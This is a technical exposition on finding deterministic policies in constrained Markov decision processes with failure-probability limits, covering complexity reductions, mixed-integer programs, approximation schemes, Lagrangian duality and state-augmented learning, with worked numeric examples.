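In a constructed example, the process moves from s₀ to one of n states, each with probability 1/n. In state i, the agent takes either a risky action, with reward vᵢ and failure probability wᵢ, or a safe action with no reward and no risk. The run then ends. Without discounting, a policy that takes the risk in a set X of states has

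V(s₀) = (1/n) Σ vᵢ and P(s₀) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ, with both sums running over the states i in X.

The constraint P(s₀) ≤ θ holds exactly when the wᵢ in X add up to at most nθ. Finding the best deterministic policy therefore means solving a knapsack problem with capacity nθ and items of weight wᵢ and value vᵢ. Every knapsack problem fits this form once we divide its weights and capacity by a large enough number, so a fast algorithm for finding the best deterministic policy would solve every knapsack problem quickly.

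Take n = 3 and θ = 0.05, which gives the bag a capacity of 0.15.

| State | Reward vᵢ | Failure probability wᵢ | Reward per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.08 | 112.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.075 | 106.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.075 | 106.7 |

State 1 offers the most reward per unit of risk, but taking that risk leaves a capacity of only 0.07. This is too little for state 2 or state 3, so the policy earns only 9/3 = 3. The best deterministic policy takes the risk in states 2 and 3, which uses the capacity exactly and earns 16/3 ≈ 5.33. A randomized policy can take the risk in a state only some of the time, so it is optimal to start with the state that has the best ratio. This policy takes the risk in state 1 always and in state 2 with probability 0.07/0.075 ≈ 0.93, and earns about 5.49.

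A run from s₀ can reach each state in only one way, so memory doesn't help. The problem is therefore hard for all deterministic policies, including those that depend on the history.

### The same problem with a limit in every state

Suppose the limit applies in every state, so the agent may take the risk in state i only if wᵢ ≤ θ. This makes the problem easy in the current example because s₀ has no direct risk of failure, so the agent can take every risk that is individually allowed.

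The difficulty returns if the agent can also fail directly in s₀, with probability p. Then

P(s₀) = p + (1 − p)(1/n) Σ wᵢ.

With the same three states from the table, but θ raised to 0.1 and p set to 1/19, each risk is within the limit on its own. However, P(s₀) ≤ 0.1 again requires the chosen wᵢ to add up to at most 0.15, so this is the same knapsack problem as before. In general, scaling the weights so that none exceeds θ and setting p = (nθ − C)/(n − C) gives a knapsack of capacity C. Finding the deterministic policy with the highest V(s₀) is therefore NP-hard even when all competing policies must satisfy the uniform constraint.

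### Hamiltonian cycles and stationary policies

Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems because rounding the values quickly gives good approximate solutions. Finding the best deterministic policy can be much harder if the policy must also be stationary.

In 2000, Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case of finding the best deterministic stationary policy under constraints. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every node exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard.

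A constructed example shows the connection for failure probabilities. Let the states be N towns and the actions be the one-way roads between them. The run starts in town 1. Each move succeeds with probability q = 1 − 1/N, and otherwise the run ends safely. Returning to town 1 earns a reward of 1 but counts as a failure. Without discounting, a policy whose route returns to town 1 after k moves has V(s₀) = P(s₀) = qᵏ.

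Set θ = q^N. A policy that returns in fewer than N moves exceeds the limit. A deterministic stationary policy can't return for the first time after more than N moves, because it would have to visit some other town twice first, and would then repeat the same loop forever. So a policy can earn something within the limit only by returning after exactly N moves, having visited every town once. The best value is therefore q^N, or about 0.35 for ten towns, if a Hamiltonian cycle exists, and 0 if it doesn't.

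Because the alternative is 0, an algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best value would reveal whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. So unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best value for deterministic stationary policies.

A policy with memory can circle through a few other towns until enough moves have passed and then return to town 1. Such a route is easy to find by working backwards from town 1, one move at a time, and finding it doesn't show whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists. Allowing memory removes this obstacle to approximation, although the knapsack example shows that finding the exact optimum remains hard.

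Allowing randomized policies also makes the problem easy if reward and cost share a discount factor. But Feinberg proved that with several discount factors, finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomize.

The geometry of occupancy measures explains why linear programming doesn't help. In a discounted problem, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to the deterministic stationary policies. The constraint cuts through this polytope and creates new corners, where the policy randomizes. A linear program finds the best corner but can't exclude the new ones. Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2020) use the same geometry in *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* to reduce the search for a Hamiltonian cycle to a search for particular corners of a set of discounted occupancy measures.

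### Finding any feasible policy

Finding some feasible policy is easy when there is a single limit on the failure probability. The designer computes the policy that minimizes P from every state and checks whether P*(s₀) ≤ θ. For a model with H steps, S states and A actions, McMahan notes that backward induction finds a minimum-cost policy in time proportional to HS²A.

With two limits, even this becomes hard. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) proves it with a process that moves from the start to state i with probability proportional to a whole number aᵢ. In state i, the agent chooses between two final states, g₁ and g₂. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a deterministic policy must reach each final state with probability at least 1/2. It then has to split the numbers into two groups that each sum to 11 (3 + 8 and 5 + 6). Finding such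 a split is NP-hard in general. If g₁ and g₂ are two kinds of failure, the same requirement limits the probability of each to 1/2.

This also explains why the best policy is hard to find under one limit. Deciding whether a deterministic policy can achieve both P(s₀) ≤ θ and V(s₀) ≥ v is a problem with two limits.

Finding a policy that satisfies a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget is hard even with no other requirement. Suppose an electric car has to complete a series of stages. On each stage it can take a detour that uses a known amount of charge, or a short road that uses almost none but is blocked with a small probability, in which case the car runs out of charge. To minimize the probability of running out, the driver has to choose the detours that together avoid the most risk without using more charge than the battery holds, which is again a knapsack problem. A backward pass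 over states that include the charge used so far would find the safest policy, but the number of possible totals can double with every stage.

Randomizing doesn't help the driver, because a deterministic policy can achieve the lowest probability. McMahan notes that among the common constraint types, only those on expected cost become easy when the policy may randomize.

A problem with an almost-sure budget is intermediate in difficulty. Backward induction finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, so feasibility is easy to check. But if the driver can use battery charge to collect rewards, choosing the best set of rewards that is certain to stay within the budget is a knapsack problem.

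### Exact solutions by mixed-integer programming

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an exact search may still succeed on many practical problems. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) turn the search for a deterministic stationary policy into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

In the form that Delgrange and colleagues give for total rewards, the program contains the flow equations for the occupancy measure y(s, a) and a switch z(s, a) for each action. The switch is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Two further conditions connect the switches to the occupancy measure:

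- Σ z(s, a) = 1 for every state s, with the sum running over a
- y(s, a) ≤ Y(s, a) z(s, a), where Y(s, a) is an upper bound on how often any policy uses a in s.

The bounds for the taxi are 10 fast rides and 2 slow ones. Switching on "fast" forces y(slow) to 0, and the flow equation then gives y(fast) = 10, twice what the constraint allows. So "slow" is the only deterministic choice that satisfies the constraint, and its reward is 2.

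To avoid trying every combination of switches, a solver normally starts by letting them take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the reward. It then fixes the switches one by one and abandons a branch as soon as its upper bound is no higher than the reward of a policy already found. For the taxi, the fractional solution sets both switches to 1/2 and has a reward of 11, the value of the best randomized policy, while the best deterministic policy has a reward of 2. When the bounds are this loose in a large model, the solver has to explore many branches before it can rule them out.

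Requiring determinism has an advantage when V is discounted and P is not. The search for a randomized policy is then no longer a linear program. For deterministic policies, the occupancy measures for reward and failure can each have their own flow equations while the same switches restrict both, and all conditions remain linear. Dolgov and Durfee's method allows several discount factors in the objective and the constraints. They point out that, with a single discount factor, earlier methods could find only randomized policies.

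Delgrange and colleagues also give a larger program, with an unknown for the value of every objective in every state. Its equations can have spurious solutions, as the equation P = P does for the parked car. These are harmless when P has an upper limit, because the true failure probability is the smallest solution. With undiscounted rewards, however, a solver could count reward that the policy never earns, so the program has additional switches that detect groups of states in which the process stays forever.

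Delgrange and colleagues ran experiments on 13 benchmark problems, some with tens of thousands of states and many with more than 10^10,000 deterministic stationary policies. They approximated the whole Pareto front, the set of achievable combinations of objective values that no other combination beats in every respect. When the objectives are value and failure probability, the front gives the best V(s₀) for every θ, so a designer can see where loosening the limit slightly would raise the value enough to be worthwhile.

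They also allow a fixed amount of memory by giving each state several copies. For the taxi, two copies are enough, one for the first ride and one for all later rides. If the driver goes slow on the first ride and fast on all later rides, the shift continues past the first ride with probability 0.5. The reward is therefore 1 + 0.5 · 20 = 11, and the failure probability is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. This policy matches the best randomized policy using one bit of memory. But after completing the first ride, the driver faces a failure probability of 0.2, twice the threshold.

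### McMahan's approximation scheme

The exact methods can take exponential time. For runs with a fixed number of steps, H, McMahan's 2024 paper shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best value without exceeding the limit, provided the policy may use memory.

The scheme begins by exchanging the objective and the constraint. Instead of maximizing reward within a risk limit, it minimizes risk while earning at least a given reward. The state includes a value demand v, the expected reward that the policy must still earn. Let Pₜ(s, v) be the lowest failure probability from state s at step t under this demand. When the agent picks an action a, it also picks a demand v(s′) for each possible next state. Working backwards from the last step,

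Pₜ(s, v) = min over a and v(·) of Σ T(s′ | s, a) Pₜ₊₁(s′, v(s′)),

where the agent may make any choice for which

r(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

A demand above 0 cannot be met after the last step, so the scheme gives it an infinite cost. The best value from s₀ is the largest v for which P₁(s₀, v) ≤ θ.

The agent now distributes required reward, rather than permitted risk, over the next states. This helps when the algorithm rounds, because an error in a value demand loses some reward, whereas an error in a risk allowance could push the risk over the limit.

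Even a single update can be a knapsack problem, because the agent has to decide which next states should supply the reward. McMahan's algorithm goes through the next states one at a time. For each total reward collected so far, it records only the lowest risk at which that total can be achieved. In the three-state example, this produces the following list.

| Reward | Lowest risk | States where the agent takes the risk |
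|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 2.67 | 0.025 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.0267 | 1 |
| 5.33 | 0.05 | 2 and 3 |
| 5.67 | 0.0517 | 1 and either 2 or 3 |
| 8.33 | 0.0767 | All |

The highest reward with a risk of at most 0.05 is 5.33, as before. The eight possible sets have merged into six entries. But with 50 next states, there could be 2⁵⁰ different totals, or about 10¹⁵.

Rounding keeps the list short. After each next state, the algorithm rounds the total down to a multiple of a small number δ, and it restricts the value demands to the same multiples. If all totals lie between 0 and 10 and δ = 0.01, at most 1,001 entries remain. The errors accumulate over the next states and over time, so δ must shrink as the model grows. McMahan sets

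δ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1),

where ε is the loss of value that the designer accepts. Each step loses at most (S + 1)δ, namely δ for each of up to S next states and another δ for rounding the demands. Over H steps, and with one more rounding at the start, the total loss is at most ε.

The theorem states that the algorithm either correctly reports that no deterministic policy is feasible or returns one whose value is at least V* − ε, where V* is the best value of any feasible deterministic policy. The returned policy meets the limit with no allowance for error, because the algorithm calculates its risk without rounding. Rounding down makes the demands easier to satisfy, so it can only lower the minimum risk.

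The running time is at most proportional to H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³, where r is the largest absolute reward. A faster variant in the paper's appendix rounds differences instead of sums and has a bound of H⁵S⁴A r²/ε². Both bounds are polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the model if r isn't too large. If rewards can be very large but are never negative, the algorithm can instead round to powers of a fixed number, which limits the loss to a fraction ε of V*.

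A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow in practice. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 3, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression in the running-time bound is about 5 · 10¹² for the faster variant and about 10¹⁷ for the original. A model of this size has only 3.5 billion deterministic stationary policies, so checking them all would be quicker, though it would miss the better policies that use memory. The scheme scales better, because doubling the number of states multiplies the bound for the faster variant by 16 but squares the number of stationary policies.

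McMahan cuts off an endless discounted run once the remaining rewards are negligible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, they total less than 0.1 after about 690 steps. Cost can still accumulate after that, so McMahan assumes that the agent always has an action without cost, such as parking a car. Where no such action exists, the designer could add a cost of P*(s) for ending the fixed period in state s and let the agent follow the safest policy from there.

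The scheme covers constraints whose cost the algorithm can compute by processing the costs of the next states one at a time. These include almost-sure constraints, anytime constraints, and limits on expected cost, such as limits on the probability of failure. The scheme doesn't cover limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, or combinations of several such constraints.

### Allowing a small violation

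When finding a feasible policy is already NP-hard, an efficient algorithm can't guarantee a policy that meets the limits exactly. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the policy exceed each limit by up to ε. The state includes the remaining budget, which the agent divides among the next states as it would a risk allowance. The algorithm rounds costs up but compares them with a slightly looser budget, so it keeps every policy that satisfies the original limits. For finite models, the resulting policy's value is at least V*.

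This result applies to several expected costs at once, to chance constraints and to mixtures of different types. For a chance constraint with budget B, the total cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most θ + ε. This is consistent with the earlier finding that chance constraints are impossible to approximate efficiently, because that finding concerns policies that stay within the original limit. The running time grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so the method is efficient only for a few. With continuous states, the result covers a narrower class of constraints, and the value may also fall short by ε.

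For finite models and deterministic policies with memory, the results are as follows.

| Constraint | Find any feasible policy | Find the best policy | Efficient approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on failure probability or expected cost | Easy | NP-hard | Value within ε, limit met |
| One almost-sure or anytime budget | Easy | NP-hard | Value within ε, limit met |
| One limit on the probability of exceeding a budget | NP-hard | NP-hard | No loss of value, limits exceeded by at most ε |
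| Two or more limits on expected cost | NP-hard | NP-hard | No loss of value, limits exceeded by at most ε |

A designer who can't accept any violation could tighten the limit by ε in advance. But the algorithm's guarantee is then relative to the best policy that meets the tighter limit, which may be much worse than the best policy under the original limit. In the three-state example, lowering θ from 0.05 to 0.049 reduces the best value from 5.33 to 3. For a single limit on failure probability, the 2024 scheme is therefore the better choice.

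All of these methods require known transition probabilities. Montenegro and colleagues instead learn deterministic policies with policy gradients, which improve a policy's parameters in small steps. Part of their convergence proof relies on a condition linking the learning rates for these parameters and the Lagrange multiplier.

### Are these policies optimal from every state?

None of these methods produces a single stationary policy that is optimal from every state, and in some examples, such as the one with a, c and d, no such policy exists. The mixed-integer programs maximize V(s₀) and impose the limits only at s₀. The larger program of Delgrange and colleagues has a variable for each state's failure probability, so a designer could add the condition P(s) ≤ θ for every state. The result would be the best policy from s₀ among those that are safe everywhere, but another of those policies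 could still earn more from other states.

McMahan's 2024 scheme comes closer because one table gives a nearly optimal policy for every starting state, as a table of risk allowances does, but the action depends on the demand as well as the state. The backward pass computes P₁(s, v) for every state s, so the designer can look up the largest demand that meets the limit from any starting state. In the example with a, c and d, an agent that starts in c or d begins with a demand of 10 and takes the risky action. An agent that starts in a begins with a demand of 6.65 and passes on a demand of 10 to either c or d and 4 to the other.

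Without a further condition, the agent's failure probability may rise above θ during the run. To prevent this, the designer can treat a demand as impossible in any non-failure state where its lowest risk exceeds θ. The approximation guarantee still holds among the policies that meet this requirement, because rounding demands down never raises the lowest risk and so never excludes any of these policies.

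## Lagrangian relaxation

Unlike mixed-integer programs and McMahan's scheme, Lagrangian relaxation can work without a known model. It penalizes the agent by λ per unit of failure probability and adjusts λ until the policy meets the threshold. For any fixed λ, the problem has no constraint, so every standard method for MDPs applies, including reinforcement learning from sampled runs.

### A price for failure

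The Lagrangian of the basic constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = V(s₀; π) − λ [P(s₀; π) − θ], with λ ≥ 0.

A policy that exceeds the threshold pays λ for each unit of excess, and a policy below it earns a credit at the same rate. The dual function gives the best result the agent can achieve at a given price:

d(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Let V* be the best value of any feasible policy. For a feasible policy, the bracket is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least V(s₀; π). Every λ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound, d(λ) ≥ V*. The dual problem is to find the smallest of these bounds, D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of d(λ). The duality gap is D* − V*.

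Since λθ is the same for all policies, the agent can simply maximize V − λP. If V and P are both undiscounted or have the same discount factor, this is an ordinary MDP in which action a earns r(s, a) − λc(s, a) in state s, where c(s, a) is again the probability that the action leads directly to failure. A single deterministic stationary policy is then optimal from every state. If only V is discounted, the penalty for failure grows over time relative to the reward. With γ = 0.99, it is 2.7 times as large at step 100 as at the start, so the best policy may depend on the time step. The examples below omit discounting.

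For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ with slope θ − P(s₀; π). The dual function is the highest of these lines at each λ, which makes it convex, and its slope is θ − P for whichever policy is best at that price. Moving downhill gives the update

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η [P(s₀; πₖ) − θ]),

where πₖ is a best policy at price λₖ and η is a step size. The price rises after a violation and falls if there is slack. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and updating the price are called primal-dual methods.

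### No price selects the middle action

In the three-action example with θ = 0.1, the Lagrangian of each action is as follows.

| λ | Risky: 10 − 0.1λ | Middle: 6 + 0.02λ | Safe: 4 + 0.1λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 30 | 7 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 40 | 6 | 6.8 | 8 |

The risky action is best for λ < 30 and the safe action for λ > 30. The middle action is never best, because it beats the safe one only for λ < 25 and the risky one only for λ > 33.3. The dual function falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 7 at λ = 30, then rises. Its minimum, D* = 7, equals the value of the coin toss between risky and safe. The best deterministic value is 6, so the duality gap is 0 for randomized policies and 1 for deterministic ones.

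On the chart of value against failure probability, λ is the slope of a line that the agent raises as far as it can while still touching the triangle of achievable points. The line always touches the triangle on its top edge, so it never reaches the middle action, which lies below that edge. If the middle action had a value of 7, it would be the best action for λ between 25 and 37.5. The dual solution would then be λ = 25, where the middle and risky actions tie, and a designer could obtain the middle action by raising λ slightly. In the original example, raising λ slightly above 30 leads to the safe action, which has a value of only 4.

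The optimal multiplier λ also gives the rate at which the best randomized value rises as the threshold loosens. At λ = 30, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.11 increases that value by 0.3, although the best deterministic value stays at 6. The dual value is also useful for checking policies found by other methods. For example, D* = 7 implies that no feasible policy can improve on the middle action by more than 1.

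### Updates that never settle

If λ starts at 0 and the step size is η = 40, λ rises by 4 each round the agent takes the risky action, which exceeds the threshold by 0.1. The agent takes this action for eight rounds, while λ climbs from 0 to 28. At λ = 32 it switches to the safe action, which brings λ back to 28, and the agent then alternates between the two actions forever. A smaller η reduces the swings in λ but not those in the policy, whose failure probability is still either 0.2 or 0. A designer who stops the procedure gets one of these two policies, depending on the round.

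Only the average over rounds comes close to the threshold. Because cutting λ off at 0 can only raise it, adding up the first K updates gives

average of P(s₀; πₖ) − θ ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK).

After 100 rounds λ is 32, and the average failure probability is 0.1 + 32/4,000 = 0.108. After 1,000 rounds the average is 0.1008. As long as λ stays bounded, the average violation approaches zero as the rounds continue. The designer can turn this average into a policy by choosing risky or safe at random at the start of each run. This is the same kind of lottery as the taxi driver's coin toss and is open to the same objection.

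### When the duality gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that D* = V* under four conditions: rewards and costs are bounded, all totals use the same discount, some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition), and the agent may use any randomized policy. For finite MDPs, the occupancy linear program gives the same result without Slater's condition.

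The proof shows that the best value is a concave function of the threshold. Given the best policies for two different thresholds, some randomized policy has the average of their occupancy measures, so its reward and cost are also the averages of theirs. The best value at the average threshold is therefore at least the average of the two best values. In the three-action example, the function is 4 + 30θ up to θ = 0.2.

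Deterministic policies don't allow this averaging, and their best value rises in jumps. The dual value follows the straight line above these jumps, so the gap is 0.4 at θ = 0.08, 1 at θ = 0.1, 3.7 at θ = 0.19 and 0 at θ = 0.2.

A second theorem by Paternain and colleagues covers restricted classes of policies, such as those that a neural network can represent. If the class can approximate every randomized policy to within ε, the dual value for the class is below V* by at most a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). They conclude that parametrizing the policy causes almost no loss. But a dual value close to V* doesn't imply that any feasible policy in the class achieves it. In a finite MDP, some deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian for any fixed multiplier, so restricting the class to deterministic policies leaves the dual function unchanged. In the example, the dual value is 7 with or without this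 restriction, even though no feasible deterministic policy has a value above 6.

Paternain and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid with two bridges. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with probability 99%. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the relaxed problem exactly in each round, the duality gap effectively vanished. With only one policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly. It was also larger when the policy had to treat groups of neighboring cells alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent didn't learn a successful policy. With the finest representation, the agent learned to use the safe bridge. This example favors deterministic policies, because even the best randomized policy could take the shorter route in only about one run in a hundred, so always using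 the safe bridge gives up very little reward.

The paper also shows that if the agent solves each priced problem exactly, d(λ) eventually comes within about ηB/2 of the optimum D*, where B bounds the squared violation. In the three-action example with η = 40, the squared violation is 0.01, so the bound is 0.2. The procedure gets no closer than this, since d(28) = d(32) = 7.2.

Even randomized policies can have a duality gap if the designer knows the transition probabilities only within a range and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through an example in which the best policy again switches between two extremes at a single value of λ. The gap disappears when the designer knows the probabilities exactly. The averaging argument fails for worst-case totals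 because the worst model for a mixture of two policies need not be the worst model for either of them.

For joint chance constraints, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most λ̂θH/(H + 1), the amount by which the stricter surrogate can fall short of V*. They consider policies that depend only on the original state. If the agent also knows the time step and whether a violation has already occurred, the joint chance constraint becomes a limit on an expected total, and there is no gap when policies can be randomized.

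### What a single price guarantees in each state

For a fixed multiplier λ, a single deterministic policy maximizes V(s) − λP(s) from every state s, whereas the constrained problem may have no uniformly optimal deterministic policy. In each state, the relaxed problem's policy takes on additional risk only if this raises V(s) by at least λ per unit of risk, which doesn't guarantee that P(s) stays below θ.

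Suppose 1% of runs reach a state e, where the agent can either stop safely for no reward or earn 50 through an action that is certain to fail. At λ = 30, the failing action is worth 50 − 30 = 20, more than the 0 from stopping, so the agent always fails in e. This adds only 0.01 to P(s₀), and the update keeps the overall average within the limit by making the agent take less risk in other states.

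The optimal Lagrange multiplier also depends on where runs start. In the example with a, c and d, a risky action in c or d adds 6 to the reward and 0.1 to the failure probability, so it is worthwhile when the multiplier is below 60. If runs start in a, the optimal multiplier is 60 and the dual value is 6.8, which is the best V(a) a feasible randomized policy can achieve. All four deterministic policies tie at this multiplier, including the two best feasible ones, which each take the risky action in only one of c and d. At any other multiplier, the agent takes both risks or neither.

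If runs start in state c instead, the risky action just meets the limit, so every multiplier from 0 to 60 is optimal. A multiplier of 30 gives P(a) = 0.145. Raising the multiplier slightly above 60 makes state a safe, but reduces the reward of an agent that starts in c by 6.

### A multiplier for every state

To enforce P(s) ≤ θ in every state, a designer can give each state its own multiplier λ(s). With μ(s) as the probability that a run starts in s, the Lagrangian becomes

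Σ μ(s) V(s; π) − Σ λ(s) [P(s; π) − θ], with both sums running over s.

Each λ(s) then rises if P(s) is above θ and falls if it is below. This corrects the agent's behavior in e. With λ(s₀) = 30, failing in e adds 0.01 · (50 − 30) = 0.2 to the Lagrangian, so the agent stops failing there once λ(e) exceeds 0.2. If the multipliers stay bounded, the limit now holds in each state on average over rounds, but not necessarily in every round.

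The conflict between c and d remains. Suppose runs start in a, c and d with probability 1/3 each. A risky action in c adds 2.95 to the average reward and 0.0475 to P(a), so it is worthwhile when λ(a) is below 2.95/0.0475, or about 62. The calculation for d is the same, so the agent takes both risks when λ(a) is below this threshold and neither when it is above. The multipliers for c and d don't help, since neither state exceeds the limit.

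The relaxed problem also becomes harder to solve. Its objective counts rewards from the states where runs start, but failures from every state with a positive multiplier. For a stationary policy, the effective penalty for risk in a state depends on how often the agent visits that state from each of these two sets of starting states, which depends on the policy itself. The agent can no longer improve the policy one state at a time, as it can in an ordinary MDP.

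In a state where no policy meets θ, the multiplier grows forever. Suppose the agent fails in a with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05. If η = 40 and the agent takes the risks in both c and d, P(a) is 0.235 and λ(a) rises by 5.4 per round. After 13 rounds λ(a) passes 67, above which the risks in c and d are no longer worthwhile. P(a) then falls to 0.15, which is still above θ, so λ(a) keeps rising by 2 per round and the agent never takes a risk in c or d again. This makes a as safe as possible, which goes beyond the least-unsafe requirement of Lee and colleagues. But every agent that starts in c or d loses a reward of 6, even though no policy can bring a within the limit. The designer can cap the multipliers, but the cap then determines how much reward in c is worth giving up for safety in a.

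In a large model, the designer would have to replace the table of multipliers with a function fitted to data. The states that need protection most are often rare, so there is little data for learning their multipliers.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) keeps one multiplier per constraint but treats its current value as part of the state. The paper's motivating example has three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent moves to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

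Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the constraints with rewards of 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time in R₀, the most it can. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ forever, and the same applies to λ₂ and R₂. None of these policies is feasible. When both multipliers equal 1, all policies earn the same, so knowing the optimal multipliers does not help identify an optimal policy.

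The method has two phases. During training, the agent solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem to learn a policy π(s, λ) that is the best response for each possible value of the multipliers λ. During operation, the multipliers keep changing according to what the agent achieves, and the policy changes with them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then satisfy every constraint with probability 1, and that the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B here bounds the violation in a single step. The proof requires bounded rewards, a policy that satisfies every constraint by a margin, and unbiased estimates of each policy's averages.

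In a finite MDP, π(s, λ) can be deterministic, since the relaxed problem has a deterministic solution for any fixed multipliers. The multipliers act as memory, which replaces randomization. As long as λ₁ stays above 0, it is proportional to the shortfall in the agent's time in R₁, and when this shortfall becomes large enough, the agent returns to R₁ and stays there. In this small example, a much simpler memory would also work, since the agent can follow the fixed cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ and spend exactly a third of its time in each place.

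In a simulation of the three places, no single rollout met the requirement for R₁ exactly, but the average over 1,000 rollouts of 10 steps did. Ordinary primal-dual learning, which changes the policy gradually instead of looking up the best response, switched in the same way but with a long delay. The multiplier λ₁ crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. Meanwhile, λ₁ kept growing, which led to larger temporary violations.

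Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method in a continuous square with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. But there was no other reward to maximize, so the experiment tested whether the method finds feasible behavior but not whether that behavior is close to optimal.

The paper suggests averaging the policies from all rounds instead of updating λ during operation. This works if the agent picks one of them at random and follows it for a long time. Averaging their action probabilities in each state doesn't work, just as the taxi driver can't toss the coin before every ride. In the example with three places, the agent would then spend only 27% of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, less than the required third.

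Long-run averages suit tasks such as monitoring, where the agent can make up for a shortfall later, but not a crash that ends the run. A designer could carry λ over from one run to the next to regulate the share of runs that fail. In the three-action example with η = 40, a failure raises λ by 36 and a run without failure lowers it by 4. Once λ has fallen to 28, the agent takes the risky action in every run until it fails. A failure at λ = 28 raises it to 64, and nine safe runs follow. In the long run at most one run in ten fails, but the agent takes risks after a period without failures and becomes careful only after a failure. A risk allowance, by contrast, limits the failure probability of each run before it begins.

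Some methods track the constraint in the state without learning a response to every λ. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and reduces the agent's reward when that cost exceeds the budget. The learner can then trace a violation to particular steps. The approach also handles limits on the probability of exceeding a budget. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues proposed an infinite penalty, intended to rule out violations altogether.

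*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead. At each step the agent receives r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z is the running total for the constraint, z′ is its next value and Φ is a Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Over a run, all the Φ terms cancel except the first and the last, so the total penalty depends only on the final running total. An extra unit of deficit adds a larger penalty when the deficit is already large, as with a rising λ, but the penalty per unit is capped. This cap keeps the values bounded, which the paper's method requires to limit both the lost reward and the total violation during learning.

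### Learning a policy from sampled runs

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner can improve the policy with gradients estimated from sampled runs. Chen and colleagues derived such a gradient for the probability that a whole run stays safe:

gradient of Pr(safe run) = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and G is 1 if every state of the run is safe and 0 otherwise. The formula holds because the probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities, which don't depend on the parameters, and action probabilities, which do. Each update makes the actions in safe runs more likely. Unsafe runs contribute nothing, so a learner that fails in almost every early run gets very little information.

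The 2023 version replaces G at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, if the run has been safe so far. A run that fails at step 15 can still contribute information from its earlier steps. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of these weights varies less than before. The proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms, so they acknowledge that it gives only an intuition about the gradient estimate itself.

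The learner combines this gradient with that of the reward and updates λ after each run. If it solves the λ-penalized problem to within ε in every round, the failure probability averaged over rounds is at most θ in the long run, and the average value is at most η(1 − θ)²/2 + ε below V*. The experiments used a less computationally demanding version with one gradient step per round, which these theorems don't cover.

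In one experiment, an agent crossed a square with five obstacles in 20 steps, with a safety target of 95%. After 250,000 runs, both versions of the gradient came close to the target with similar returns, but λ settled near 20 with the first version and near 10 with the second. The optimal λ depends on the problem and not on how the learner estimates gradients, so unless a range of values is optimal, at least one of the versions had not solved the dual problem.

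In PointGoal1, another simulated navigation task, the agent was safe in 94.3% of runs with the probability constraint and 89.4% with the cumulative constraint. Its average returns were 6.8 and 5.6, respectively. The returns varied by about 6 in either direction, so only the difference in safety might be meaningful. Without a constraint, the agent earned 14.8 and was safe in 80.6% of runs. All the policies in the navigation experiments with obstacles and in the spacecraft landing task were randomized.

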